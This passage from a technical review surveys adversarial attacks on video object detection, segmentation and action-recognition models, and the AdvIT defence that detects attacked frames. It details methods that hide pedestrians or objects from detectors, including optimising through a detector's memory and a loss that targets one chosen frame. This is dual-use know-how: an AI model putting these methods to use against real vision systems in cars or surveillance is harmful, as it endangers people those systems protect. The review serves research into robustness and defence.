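### A network that generates perturbations

Wei, Liang and colleagues moved the slow optimisation into the training of a generator, a network that takes a clean frame and returns a perturbed one in a single pass. The attacker needs the detector's gradients to train the generator, but not to run the attack. The training loss has four parts.

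- The adversarial loss involves a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell perturbed frames from clean ones. The generator learns to produce frames that the discriminator takes for clean. This arrangement is known as a generative adversarial network, or GAN.
- The similarity loss is the distance between the clean frame and the perturbed one.
- The class loss is the one from DAG, applied to each confident proposal of Faster R-CNN.
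- The feature loss disturbs what the backbone extracts from the frame, before the detector forms any boxes.

The feature loss is there to make the attack transfer to one-stage detectors such as SSD, which have no proposals for the class loss to act on. The versions of SSD and Faster R-CNN in these experiments both used the VGG-16 backbone, so disturbing its features can harm both. The feature loss is

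$$L_{\text{feature}} = \sum_{m} \big\| A_m \circ (X_m - R_m) \big\|_2,$$

where $X_m$ is the grid of features at layer $m$ of the backbone and $R_m$ is a grid of random numbers, fixed before training. Lowering this loss pulls the features towards meaningless values. The symbol $\circ$ means that each difference is multiplied by a weight from $A_m$, which is large where Faster R-CNN sees objects.

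Wei, Liang and colleagues weight each pixel by adding up the scores of all proposals that cover it and dividing by the total number of proposals. Suppose there are 300 proposals. A car pixel covered by 60 of them, with an average score of 0.9, gets a weight of 0.18. A sky pixel covered by three, with an average score of 0.5, gets 0.005. The car pixel counts 36 times as much, so the generator concentrates on the car.

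The table gives the mAP on a scale of 0 to 1. ImageNet VID is a collection of short video clips with 30 object classes. The generator was trained against Faster R-CNN, so the SSD300 rows measure transfer.

| Test data | Detector | Clean | DAG | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PASCAL VOC | SSD300 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet VID | Faster R-CNN | 0.43 | not tested | 0.03 |
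| ImageNet VID | SSD300 | 0.50 | not tested | 0.06 |

When Wei, Liang and colleagues removed the feature loss, the generator still fooled Faster R-CNN but was much less effective against SSD300. Most of the transfer to SSD300 therefore comes from the feature loss. Because the two detectors share a backbone, the result is little evidence of how well the attack transfers to detectors with a different backbone.

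The generator took 0.01 seconds per image on PASCAL VOC, which is fast enough for a live attack at 30 frames per second. For ImageNet VID the paper lists 0.3 seconds, about nine times too slow for a live attack at that rate, and does not explain the difference. The similarity loss discourages large changes but does not cap them, so the scores are hard to compare with those of attacks limited to 8/255. The paper's evidence that viewers would not notice the changes consists of example images.

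Both detectors processed every frame separately. Wei, Liang and colleagues argue that detectors that run in full only on key frames would also fail, since at comparable speed they tend to be less accurate than detectors that process every frame. Lower accuracy on clean video doesn't prove lower robustness, but the conclusion is plausible for this attack because it perturbs every frame, including the key frames.

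### One perturbation for a whole clip

The generator gives each frame its own perturbation, and no term in its loss links neighbouring frames, so the noise can change between frames and a viewer may notice flicker. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) avoids this by adding the same perturbation to every frame of a clip. The attack assumes a fixed camera, such as one that watches for people near machinery, and is meant to remove every bounding box.

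They also control the shape of the perturbation. Each colour channel of a perturbation is a matrix of changes to pixel values. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a vertical profile by a horizontal one. A set of horizontal bands is one such pattern, whereas random noise is a sum of hundreds. The strength of each pattern is its singular value, and the rank is the number of patterns with a strength above zero. The nuclear norm, $\|\cdot\|_*$, is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it favours a few strong patterns over many weak ones, so the perturbation has a low rank and looks smooth and regular.

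For a clip of $B$ frames, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} L\big(f(x_b+\delta),\, f(x_b)\big) + \sum_{c}\Big(\lambda_1 \|\delta^{c}\|_* + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\delta^{c}\|_F^2\Big),$$

where $\delta^c$ is one colour channel of the perturbation, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the two penalties. No separate budget caps the change to each pixel.

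The loss $L$ compares the detector's output on the perturbed frame with its output on the clean frame. It combines the errors in the predicted masks, counted separately for objects and background, with the total confidence of all boxes above a threshold. As printed, the formula would increase this confidence, so the term needs a negative weight for the attack to remove boxes.

Jacob and colleagues solve the problem with a method they call AO-Exp. Each update has four steps.

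1. Average the gradient of the loss over all frames of the clip.
2. Combine it with the previous gradient and the current solution, and split the result into patterns.
3. Weaken every pattern, and delete those whose strength is below $\lambda_1$.
4. Rebuild the perturbation as an average over all updates so far, in which later updates count more.

A cheaper variant keeps only the strongest pattern in step 4.

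The tests used three sets of footage from fixed cameras: seven scenes of pedestrians from PETS 2009, three views of a university building from EPFL-RLC, and 15 clips of a crossroads in Coldwater, Michigan. The main score is the box ratio, the number of boxes detected under attack divided by the number detected in the clean clip. The tests compared AO-Exp with two other attacks, both adapted to produce one perturbation per clip. LoRa-PGD is a version of PGD that limits the perturbation's rank by building it from two thin matrices. FW-Nucl restricts a norm related to the nuclear norm and optimises the perturbation with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm.

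| Attack | Box ratio, PETS 2009 | Box ratio, Coldwater |
|---|---|---|
| FW-Nucl | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| LoRa-PGD, 10% of full rank | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| LoRa-PGD, 50% of full rank | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| LoRa-PGD, full rank | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| AO-Exp | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| AO-Exp, strongest pattern only | 0.45 | 0.42 |

AO-Exp left 6% of the boxes on PETS 2009 and 19% on the Coldwater clips. It also had the lowest box ratio on EPFL-RLC. The single-pattern variant removed more than half of the boxes on the two datasets in the table. Its nuclear norm was 14 to 18, compared with 60 to 68 for the two stronger versions of LoRa-PGD.

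An attack can succeed and still leave the box ratio near 1, since false boxes may replace the ones that disappear. Jacob and colleagues therefore also report an accumulated IoU. For each frame, they add up the overlap between every clean box and every box detected under attack, then average the sums over the clip. The score can exceed 1. For example, three people standing apart give a score of 3 if their boxes don't change. AO-Exp reduced the score the most, while the competing methods left values such as 2.32 and 2.72 on the Coldwater clips. Because the score grows with the number of people in view, it can't be compared between datasets.

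In the example frames, the perturbation lies mostly in the background. The penalty alone does not ensure this, since a plain rectangle over a pedestrian is also a single pattern. The perturbation probably ends up in the background because people move while it stays in place, so noise fitted to one person's position is soon in the wrong spot. This is also why the attack needs a fixed camera, which Jacob and colleagues list as a limitation. Another limitation is that the penalty weights need tuning. The researchers set $\lambda_1$ to 0.1 for PETS 2009 and 0.75 for EPFL-RLC.

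The attack targeted Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object. The model processed each frame separately, so the attack exploits the similarity between frames but not any connection between them inside the model.

### A penalty that favours few perturbed frames

Some models combine information from several frames, so an attacker may be able to leave most frames clean and still change the output. Earlier in 2018, Xingxing Wei, the first author of the generator paper, had worked with different co-authors to attack networks that label the activity in a whole clip, such as "bench press" or "baby crawling". Their attack on recurrent networks used a penalty that makes the optimiser itself choose a small number of frames to change. Changes to the first eight frames altered the labels of later clean frames.

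Let $E_t$ be the perturbation of frame $t$ and $\|E_t\|_2$ its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The $\ell_{2,1}$ norm adds up these norms over the $T$ frames:

$$\|E\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|E_t\|_2.$$

If the attacker adds a perturbation with a norm of 1 to a single frame, the penalty is 1. If the attacker spreads the same energy evenly over four frames, each has a norm of 0.5, because $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, and the penalty rises to $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. Over 40 frames, it rises to about 6.3. An ordinary $\ell_2$ norm over the whole video would be 1 in all three cases, so it would not favor perturbing fewer frames. The nuclear norm similarly favors perturbations made from fewer patterns.

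The attack minimises

$$\lambda \|E\|_{2,1} - \ell\big(y,\, J(X+E)\big),$$

where $X$ is the clean video, $J$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $\ell$ the classification loss. The penalty treats all frames alike, but the perturbation ended up concentrated at the start of the video. In a recurrent network, an early change can influence every later step, so it does more damage for the same penalty.

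Wei and colleagues also chose in advance which frames to perturb, using a mask that sets the perturbation to zero on all other frames. They tested this on 40-frame videos from UCF-101, a dataset of 13,320 clips showing 101 activities. Perturbing one frame fooled the network on 59.7% of videos, perturbing the first four fooled it on 91.8%, and perturbing the first eight fooled it on all of them. Perturbing fewer frames also reduced computation time, from 2.85 seconds per update for all 40 frames to 0.09 seconds for one.

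When Wei and colleagues perturbed the first 20 frames, they fooled LSTM and GRU networks more often than a simple recurrent network, which retains information for less time. Attacks computed directly on each network fooled the simple one on 95.2% of videos and the other two on 100%. Perturbations transferred from other networks succeeded 82 to 84% of the time on the simple network and 92 to 97% on the LSTM and GRU. Wei and colleagues conclude that a longer memory helps the perturbation spread. The results fit that explanation, but the networks also differ in other ways.

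### Attacks that perturb a single frame

Perturbing the earliest frames makes sense for a recurrent network. For other classifiers, the attacker must find which frames have the most influence. Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) used the gradient to choose these frames in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*. The classifier they attacked takes 11 successive frames, estimates how each pixel moves from one frame to the next (the optical flow), and labels the activity from the resulting ten flow fields. Every frame except the first and last contributes to two flow fields, so changing one of these frames can corrupt both.

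Standard methods of calculating optical flow don't provide usable gradients, so Inkawhich and colleagues replaced them with FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow. They could then trace the loss back to the pixels.

1. Compute the gradient for all 11 frames and rank the frames by its average size.
2. Perturb the highest-ranked frame with one step of the fast gradient sign method.
3. Check the label. If it is still correct, perturb the next frame in the ranking.

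A stronger version recomputes the gradient and the ranking after every failed attempt. At the lowest strength tested, it reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 3.8%, and its successful attacks perturbed 2.9 frames on average. The version that computes the gradient only once reduced accuracy to 25.3%.

A single frame was enough in nearly 60% of the simpler attack's successes and just over 40% of the stronger one's. Both attacks treat the first frame identically, but the stronger one also succeeds on clips that need more frames, which lowers its share. Given the accuracies, both shares imply that one frame was enough for roughly two-fifths of the clips that the classifier had labelled correctly.

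The perturbations transferred poorly at low strength. When the classifier used Farneback, a standard flow method, perturbing all 11 frames at the weakest setting reduced its accuracy only from 68.9% to 68.3%. At the highest setting, which was seven times as strong, accuracy fell to 28.0%.

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) traced the influence of each frame to the structure of the network instead of relying on gradients. They perturbed each frame of 32-frame clips in turn, one at a time. They tested three classifiers that process the frames of a clip together, using 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 activities.

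On I3D, the most vulnerable frames were numbers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. The model's first layer processes five successive frames at a time and moves forward two frames between windows. The next layer keeps only every second result, which leaves eight windows, centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29. The first layer's average weights for the five frames, in order, are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame in each window has by far the most influence, and the last frames of the eight windows are the vulnerable ones.

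SlowFast sends all 32 frames through one branch and every fourth frame through another. Its vulnerable frames were the ones both branches use, which are frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29. The third network, ir-CSN, does not skip frames in its first layers, and its vulnerability was fairly even across the clip. It was somewhat higher at both ends, probably because the network pads the clip with zeros there.

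Hwang and colleagues then attacked only the frame where each network was most vulnerable. The table gives the share of videos whose label became wrong. For comparison, they also ran the sparse attack by Wei and colleagues.

| Network | Perturbed frame | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
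| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

The sparse attack was designed for recurrent networks, so its lower rates here are expected. The more useful finding is that a network's structure can indicate where it is vulnerable, without computing a gradient. Hwang and colleagues identified the most vulnerable frames by adding random noise to about 100 clips.

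The attack was also hard to see, since a single frame is on screen for only 33 to 40 milliseconds. In a small test, fifteen viewers compared original and perturbed versions of four videos. They often noticed the stronger perturbations in still frames, but when watching the videos, they reported a difference less often than when they compared two identical copies.

A live attacker also doesn't know where the classifier's 32-frame clip begins. Hwang and colleagues solved this by perturbing four frames in every 32, for example numbers 1, 10, 19 and 24. These numbers leave remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 0 when divided by four, so one of them falls on a vulnerable position wherever the clip starts. They used a universal perturbation computed in advance. When they fitted it to 1,000 videos, it fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 70% of the time, but only with a perturbation budget of at least 32/255.

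An attacker can also leave all the original frames untouched. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added a closing screen with the words "thanks for watching" and perturbed only that screen. Each 28-frame input contained 26 original frames and two perturbed frames of the closing screen. On UCF-101, the attack fooled six classifiers on 95 to 100% of the videos they had labelled correctly. On average, it changed the added frames less than an ordinary attack changed the original frames.

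Results were less consistent when one perturbation had to work on many videos. On UCF-101, the success rate was above 96% for four of the six classifiers, but 69.3% for a version of I3D and 47.1% for a recurrent network. Making a classifier output a particular wrong label was also harder. The attack did this on only 27.4% of videos for the same version of I3D, compared with 84.6% for an attack on the original frames.

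Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared closing screen makes different videos look more alike to the classifier, which moves them all closer to the point where the label changes. This would explain why untargeted attacks benefit more than targeted ones.

### Why clip labels do not settle the matter for masks and boxes

A clip classifier makes one decision from all its frames, so an attacker can change the decision without affecting what the model extracts from the unperturbed frames. Suppose a classifier averages its scores over ten frames, and "bench press" leads "lunges" by 1 point on each. The attacker perturbs one frame so that "lunges" leads there by 10 points. The average lead of "bench press" is now $(9 \times 1 - 10)/10 = -0.1$, so the clip gets the wrong label even though nine of the ten frames still favour the correct one. A model that outputs a separate mask for each frame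 would have got only one frame wrong.

Wei and colleagues tested a network that averages the features of the frames and cannot pass anything from one frame to the next. Perturbing half the frames still fooled it on 87.3% of videos, so a high success rate on clips does not prove that the perturbation spread between frames. Their examples of wrong labels on later, unperturbed frames are better evidence of spread, but there are only four, all from recurrent networks.

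The order of the frames also matters. Chen and colleagues added their closing screen after the original video, which works because the classifier processes the whole clip before it outputs a label. A car or a surveillance system needs masks and boxes as the frames arrive, so the model has already produced its outputs for all earlier frames by the time it receives an appended one. I3D also classifies whole clips, so the successful perturbation of frame 31 of 32 doesn't show whether changing an early frame can affect the output on a much later one.

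Even when a model carries features forward, it also receives the pixels of the current frame. If frame 14 is clean, the evidence in it may outweigh damaged features from frame 10. The extent depends on how the model combines the two, and can differ across the image. An attack on a clip classifier has to change only one label, whereas hiding a pedestrian from a segmentation model requires changing its predictions at thousands of pixels, in a region that moves from frame to frame.

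Using earlier frames could therefore make a detector easier to attack, because the attacker has more frames to perturb, or harder, because clean frames can correct the damage. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* tests which of these happens. According to its abstract, no one had studied the question before.

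## From 2019: changing the prediction on one chosen frame

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* reports that perturbing only some of the input frames was enough to fool a detector that combines several frames. An attacker who wants to change the output on one frame has to know which input frames can influence it. The attacker can learn much of this from the model's design, without running an attack.

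### Which frames can influence which outputs

Let $x_s$ be the pixels of frame $s$, and let $y_k$ be the scores the model uses to pick its labels or boxes on frame $k$. The derivative $\partial y_k / \partial x_s$ measures how much the scores on frame $k$ change when the pixels of frame $s$ change slightly. For a model that processes each frame separately, this derivative is zero unless $s = k$.

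Other models carry a running summary of the video, the state $h_t$, from frame to frame:

$$h_t = g(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = q(h_t).$$

A change to frame 10 now reaches the output on frame 14 through the states in between. By the chain rule, the derivative contains one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_s} = \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_k}\left(\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{s+1}}{\partial h_s}\right)\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_s} \quad \text{for } s < k.$$

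For frames 10 and 14, the bracket contains four factors. If each step keeps 80% of a change, 41% of it is left on frame 14 and about 0.1% after 30 frames. If each step keeps all of it, the change never fades. In a real network the factors are matrices, so one part of a change may fade quickly while another part lasts. The derivative is zero for $s > k$ because a causal model, which uses only past and present frames, has already produced $y_k$ when frame $s$ arrives.

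Some models also use later frames. If a model waits for two more frames before it labels frame 14, perturbing frame 15 or 16 can change that label too. At 30 frames per second, waiting delays the label by 67 milliseconds, which matters in a car but not for software that analyses stored footage. If a model processes a stored clip in both directions, every frame can influence every output.

If the derivative is nonzero, the attacker can change the scores on frame $k$ by slightly perturbing frame $s$, but perhaps not enough for one score to overtake another and change the label. If there is no path from frame $s$ to the output on frame $k$, no perturbation of frame $s$, however large, can change that output.

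An example shows how the attacker's influence builds up over several frames. At one pixel of a clean video, "person" scores 5 points higher than "road". The model's state is a running average that takes 80% from the previous state and 20% from the current frame. Within the budget, the attacker can shift the evidence in a single frame by 10 points towards "road", which moves the average by 2 points. The label changes if the average shifts by more than the 5-point lead.

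| | Frame 11 | Frame 12 | Frame 13 | Frame 14 | Frame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift with frames 11–14 perturbed | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Lead of "person", pedestrian visible throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shift with frames 11–13 perturbed | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Lead of "person", pedestrian hidden on frame 14 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 |

Both attacks change the label on frame 14 only. When the pedestrian is visible throughout, perturbing frame 14 alone would have failed because it would have shifted the average by only 2. The attack with the pedestrian hidden succeeds even though frame 14 is unperturbed, because a lamp post has cut the lead to 3 and the earlier perturbations have left a shift of 3.9.

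If the lead had stayed at 5, an attack on only the earlier frames could not have changed the label on frame 14 without also changing it on frame 13, because the shift starts to shrink as soon as the perturbation stops. A real model's state holds many numbers instead of one average, and an attacker may be able to store a change there that affects the output only later. This would need to be tested on trained models.

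### Key frames and optical flow

In a feature-reusing model with a key frame every five frames, the outputs for frames 11 to 14 come from the features of key frame 10. Perturbing that one key frame can therefore affect five outputs, which last 167 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. The effect would last longer in systems with fewer key frames. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses one key frame in ten, so the effect would last 333 milliseconds at the same frame rate. *How to Train Your Dragon* (Feng, Li and Li, 2020) takes its key frames from the video compression format, which stores one complete image followed by 11 frames of changes, so the effect would last 400 milliseconds.

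Warping, the step that shifts the stored features along with the objects, follows the optical flow or the coarser motion vectors that a compressed video already contains. For a position $p$ in the feature grid, Feng and colleagues write it as

$$\hat F_t[p] = F_{t-1}\big[p - M_t[p]\big],$$

where $F_{t-1}$ holds the previous frame's features and $M_t[p]$ is the estimated movement. If a pedestrian has moved three cells to the right since the key frame, the model fetches the features for cell 40 from cell 37. If an attacker has made cell 37 of the key frame look like road, the road features move to cell 40 as well. The error then follows the pedestrian down the street.

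An attacker can also influence the output by perturbing an ordinary frame between two key frames, since the model uses its pixels to estimate motion. If the model measures motion directly from the last key frame, perturbing frame 12 changes the output on frame 12 only. The network by Feng and colleagues passes features from each frame to the next, so the same perturbation could also affect frames 13 and 14. Some models warp features from the key frames on both sides, so perturbing a key frame can also affect the output on earlier frames. The table lists the possible paths from a perturbed frame to the outputs for several designs, with key frames at 5, 10 and 15 where the design has them.

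| Design | Frames that can influence the output on frame 12 | Outputs that frame 10 can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame separately | 12 | 10 |
| Key frames, motion measured from the last key frame | 10, 12 | 10–14 |
| Key frames, features passed from frame to frame | 10, 11, 12 | 10–14 |
| Key frames on both sides | 10, 12, 15 | 6–14 |
| Window of two frames on each side | 10–14 | 8–12 |
| Causal state | all up to 12 | 10 onwards |

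These ranges are upper limits. Feng and colleagues show that warping causes errors even without an attacker, and that these errors accumulate from frame to frame. Warping works poorly for people, because a walking person keeps exposing pixels that the previous frame did not contain. They add a small correction stage that adjusts the warped features using fresh features from the current frame. On Cityscapes, it raised the mIoU from 67.3 to 71.6% and reduced the speed only from 65.5 to 61.8 frames per second. For categories such as "human", the IoU rose by more than 18 points. The correction would probably also weaken an attack on a key frame, since clean pixels from the current frame would counteract the damaged features, but these figures measure accuracy without an attack.

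### Attacks on models that combine frames

No published attack seems to directly target a segmentation model that uses optical flow to warp features. The closest experiments attack either the flow estimate or a detector.

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes FlowAttack, which uses a flow network's gradients to compute a patch that corrupts the estimated motion. The patch caused large errors in encoder-decoder networks, which compress the two frames into a small grid and then expand it. It had little effect on spatial pyramid networks, which estimate the motion coarsely and then refine it. The success of an attack on a feature-warping model through its flow would therefore depend on which flow estimator the model uses. Han and colleagues use SpyNet, a spatial pyramid network.

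Han and colleagues tested videos of people in T-shirts printed with an adversarial pattern. YOLOv2 detected the wearers 4.4% of the time when it processed every frame in full, and 4.8% when it processed only key frames in full. The similar rates are weak evidence about which frames matter, since the T-shirt appeared in all of them. Better evidence comes from the defence, Themis, which finds and masks the pattern in key frames only, then warps the cleaned features to the frames in between. Detection rose above 93.8%, although the pattern was left unmasked in the other nine of every ten frames. If cleaning the key frames protects the frames between them, perturbing only the key frames should disrupt detection in those frames too, but they did not run that attack.

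An attacker who wants to perturb only key frames must know when they occur, and a fixed schedule makes them predictable. *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* (Li, 2020) describes a cloud service that labelled videos from the first frame of every second. Anyone could control its labels by inserting chosen images at those positions. Li proposes making the sampling irregular within limits. Choosing key frames irregularly would likewise make it harder to time an attack on a feature-reusing model.

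*On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, by Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), gives more direct results for detectors that keep information from many frames. It covers detectors that locate vehicles and pedestrians in three dimensions. Several of these convert the camera images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features laid out like a map around the car, and combine it with grids from earlier moments. Models with clean earlier frames were less likely to fail when the attack altered only the current frame, but errors could accumulate when it altered consecutive frames. The running average in the example above behaves the same way, shifting by 2 after one perturbed frame and by 5.9 after four.

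The protection seems to come from the clean earlier frames and not from the bird's-eye view itself. Xie, Li and colleagues found that bird's-eye-view models resisted attacks on position better than other models, but did no better against attacks on class. A version of one such model, BEVFormer, that used no earlier frames fell from 0.41 to an average of 0.16 across all attacks on the nuScenes Detection Score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines mAP with errors in position, size and speed. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023), however, concludes that bird's-eye-view models are more accurate on clean input but less robust under attack.

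In segmentation, too, *Leverage Temporal Consistency for Robust Semantic Video Segmentation* (2019) shows four successive frames in which perturbations disturbed a model that used earlier frames much less than one that did not. This evidence consists of example images.

An attacker can overcome a clean history by making sure that it isn't clean. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, insert a traffic cone into recorded drives and optimise its colours so that detectors overlook it. The cone stays at one place in the world, so it appears in the earlier frames as well as the current one, each time from the car's position at that moment. For BEVFormer, the procedure is:

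1. Reset the memory and render the cone into every frame leading up to the current one.
2. Run the detector through these frames in order, updating the memory each time.
3. Compute the loss on the current frame only.
4. Follow the gradient back through the current image and every memory update, and adjust the cone's colours within a budget.

Step 4 computes the product of derivatives from the start of this section. Cui and colleagues compared it with a version that kept the cone in the earlier frames but blocked the gradient through the memory. An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in a cone within one metre of the true position fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. The full version hid the cone more effectively. Since both versions gave the detector the same kind of altered history, the difference shows that using the gradient through the memory helps the attack.

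The loss concerns one frame, but the attack may also change earlier predictions, because the cone is present throughout and no term in the loss keeps those predictions normal. An attacker who hides a cone has no reason to add such a term.

A developer can estimate how much a model relies on earlier frames without running an attack. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) describes probes for detectors that take a clip and label its last frame. One probe blanks the last frame, another blanks a growing share of the earliest frames, and a third shuffles all frames except the last. If accuracy stays high after shuffling, the model depends mostly on the last frame. An attacker probably can't change such a model's prediction much by altering the other frames, although a small adversarial change may have effects that blanking a frame does not reveal.

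### A loss for one chosen frame

To hide a pedestrian on frame $k$ and nowhere else, the attacker must protect the rest of that frame as well as the other frames:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \ell\big(f_k(x+\delta)_p,\, y^*_p\big) \;+\; \mu\, D_{\bar M}\big(f_k(x+\delta), f_k(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{t \in N} D\big(f_t(x+\delta), f_t(x)\big).$$

The budget applies to the perturbed frames as before. $M$ is the set of pixels to relabel on frame $k$, $y^*_p$ is the label the attacker wants at pixel $p$, and $\ell$ is the loss at one pixel. The term with $D_{\bar M}$ penalises changes to the rest of frame $k$. The last term penalises changes on the frames in $N$, all the other frames that the perturbed ones can influence. $D$ should compare class probabilities instead of final labels, because labels change in jumps and provide no gradient. The weights $\mu$ and $\lambda$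 set how much collateral change the attacker accepts.

Suppose the model uses key frames 10 and 15, measures motion from the last key frame, and has no correction stage, and the attacker has chosen frame 12. Perturbing key frame 10 puts frames 10, 11, 13 and 14 into $N$. All five outputs come from the same features, so a perturbation that removes the pedestrian from one tends to remove it from the rest, and the penalty works directly against the attack. Perturbing frame 12 leaves $N$ empty, but it acts only through the estimated motion, which can move features but not create them. The attacker could move road features over the pedestrian, but could not insert a truck if frame 10 contains nothing that resembles one. Reusing features therefore helps an attacker who wants five wrong outputs in a row much more than one who wants a single wrong output.

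Experiments on optical flow suggest that such a penalty is also useful within a single output. In *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, Koren (2022) attacks the estimated motion of a vehicle and adds a term that penalizes changes to the estimated motion elsewhere. In the example images, the attack corrupts the whole flow field without this term but affects mainly the vehicle with it. Koren argues that the term makes the attack harder to detect.

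For models that process each frame separately, the last term of the loss disappears, and the 2017 attacks already demonstrated the complete result. For models that carry information from frame to frame, experiments have shown that changing some frames can alter the output on others, and that an attacker can target one moment by optimising through a detector's memory. No published experiment seems to have combined these by perturbing only earlier frames, keeping their masks or boxes normal, and changing the output on a later clean frame. Only the derivation implies that this is possible, and it does not give a success rate.

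### AdvIT: predicting a frame from earlier ones

An attack on one frame makes the model's predictions inconsistent across neighbouring frames. For example, the model may detect a pedestrian in frames 13 and 15 but not in frame 14. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses this inconsistency to detect attacked frames. It uses an earlier frame to create an approximation of the current one, then checks whether the model gives the same output for both.

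1. Estimate the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. Add a little random noise to the flow, and warp the earlier frame along it. The result, a pseudo frame, shows roughly the current scene but contains pixels from the earlier frame.
3. Do the same for one, three or five earlier frames.
4. Run the model on the current frame and on each pseudo frame, and compute a consistency score.
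5. Flag the current frame if the outputs disagree too much.

The score depends on the task. For segmentation, AdvIT compares the two label maps. For detection, it takes each box in the pseudo frame, finds the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, and averages these overlaps. If the pseudo frame has three boxes with best overlaps of 0.90, 0.84 and 0, because the third object has vanished from the current frame, the score is 0.58. For activity labels, AdvIT compares the probabilities for all frames of the clip, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

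By definition, the detection score ignores classes and averages over only the boxes in the pseudo frame. An attack that relabels every stop sign as an umbrella but leaves the boxes in place would therefore score close to 1, and so would one that only adds false boxes. Comparing the classes and checking the boxes in both directions would fix both problems.

Xiao and colleagues attacked segmentation with DAG and with Houdini, a method whose loss follows the score used to judge the task. As in the single-image attacks of 2017, the attacker chose a whole label map. Xiao and colleagues used three kinds:

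- "Remapping" starts from the model's prediction on the clean frame and shifts every class number by the same amount. The wrong regions keep the shapes of the real objects and move with them.
- "Stripe" divides the frame into 19 equal strips, each filled with one class.
- "ICCV 2019" writes the name of the conference across the frame, with different classes for the letters and the spaces.

The detection attack was DAG, used against all objects or against people only. Pose estimation, which locates a person's joints, was attacked using Houdini with two targets, "shuffle" and "transpose". The attack on activity labels was the sparse one by Wei and colleagues. The optimisation ran for up to 1,000 updates, and the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm stayed below 8 intensity levels. This is presumably an average over the pixel values, since a total of 8 over a full Cityscapes frame would be only about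 0.003 of a level per value.

The abstract claims an attack detection rate above 95%. The detailed results use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attacked frame looks less consistent than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. When the earlier frames were clean, the AUC was 100% for every segmentation attack and at least 98% for attacks on pose estimation and object detection. The next table shows the effect of the budget.

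| Earlier frames used | Segmentation, all budgets | Detection, 2/255 | Detection, 16/255 | Detection, 32/255 | Pose, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Stronger attacks on the detector were harder to identify, and using more earlier frames recovered most of the loss. The segmentation results are less surprising than they look, because all three target maps change labels over most of the frame and so produce very large disagreement. Hiding one distant pedestrian would hardly change a score computed over the whole frame, but the experiments don't include such an attack on segmentation.

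Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the check. With $X_t$ as the current frame, $E_t$ its perturbation, $g$ the model and $Y_t$ the wanted output, this attacker minimises

$$\ell\big(g(X_t + E_t), Y_t\big) + \frac{1}{30}\sum_{z=1}^{30}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(g\big(\mathrm{warp}(R(X_{t-i}, X_t + E_t) + \alpha_z,\, X_{t-i})\big), Y_t\Big).$$

$R$ estimates the flow, $n$ is the number of earlier frames in the check, and $\alpha_z$ is one of 30 random samples of the noise. The second part pushes the model toward the wrong output on the pseudo frames too. According to the abstract, the detection rate stayed almost the same. Perturbations computed for one flow estimator also transferred poorly to others.

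This follows from the formula, in which $E_t$ affects a pseudo frame only by distorting the flow. The pixels still come from $X_{t-i}$, which the attacker cannot change here. Rearranging a clean frame's pixels is a weak way to produce a chosen label map, and the random noise weakens it further. The test covers only an attacker who controls the current frame, not one who prepares the earlier frames for the attack.

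### When the earlier frames are not clean

Xiao and colleagues tested the check on videos whose earlier frames the attacker had also perturbed. The AUC for segmentation remained 100%. The lowest AUCs were 97% for detecting people and 98% for pose estimation, both when the check used one earlier frame, and both rose to 100% when it used five. The check detected even the "remapping" attack. Comparing the outputs on successive frames would reveal very little of this attack, because its wrong label maps move with the scene.

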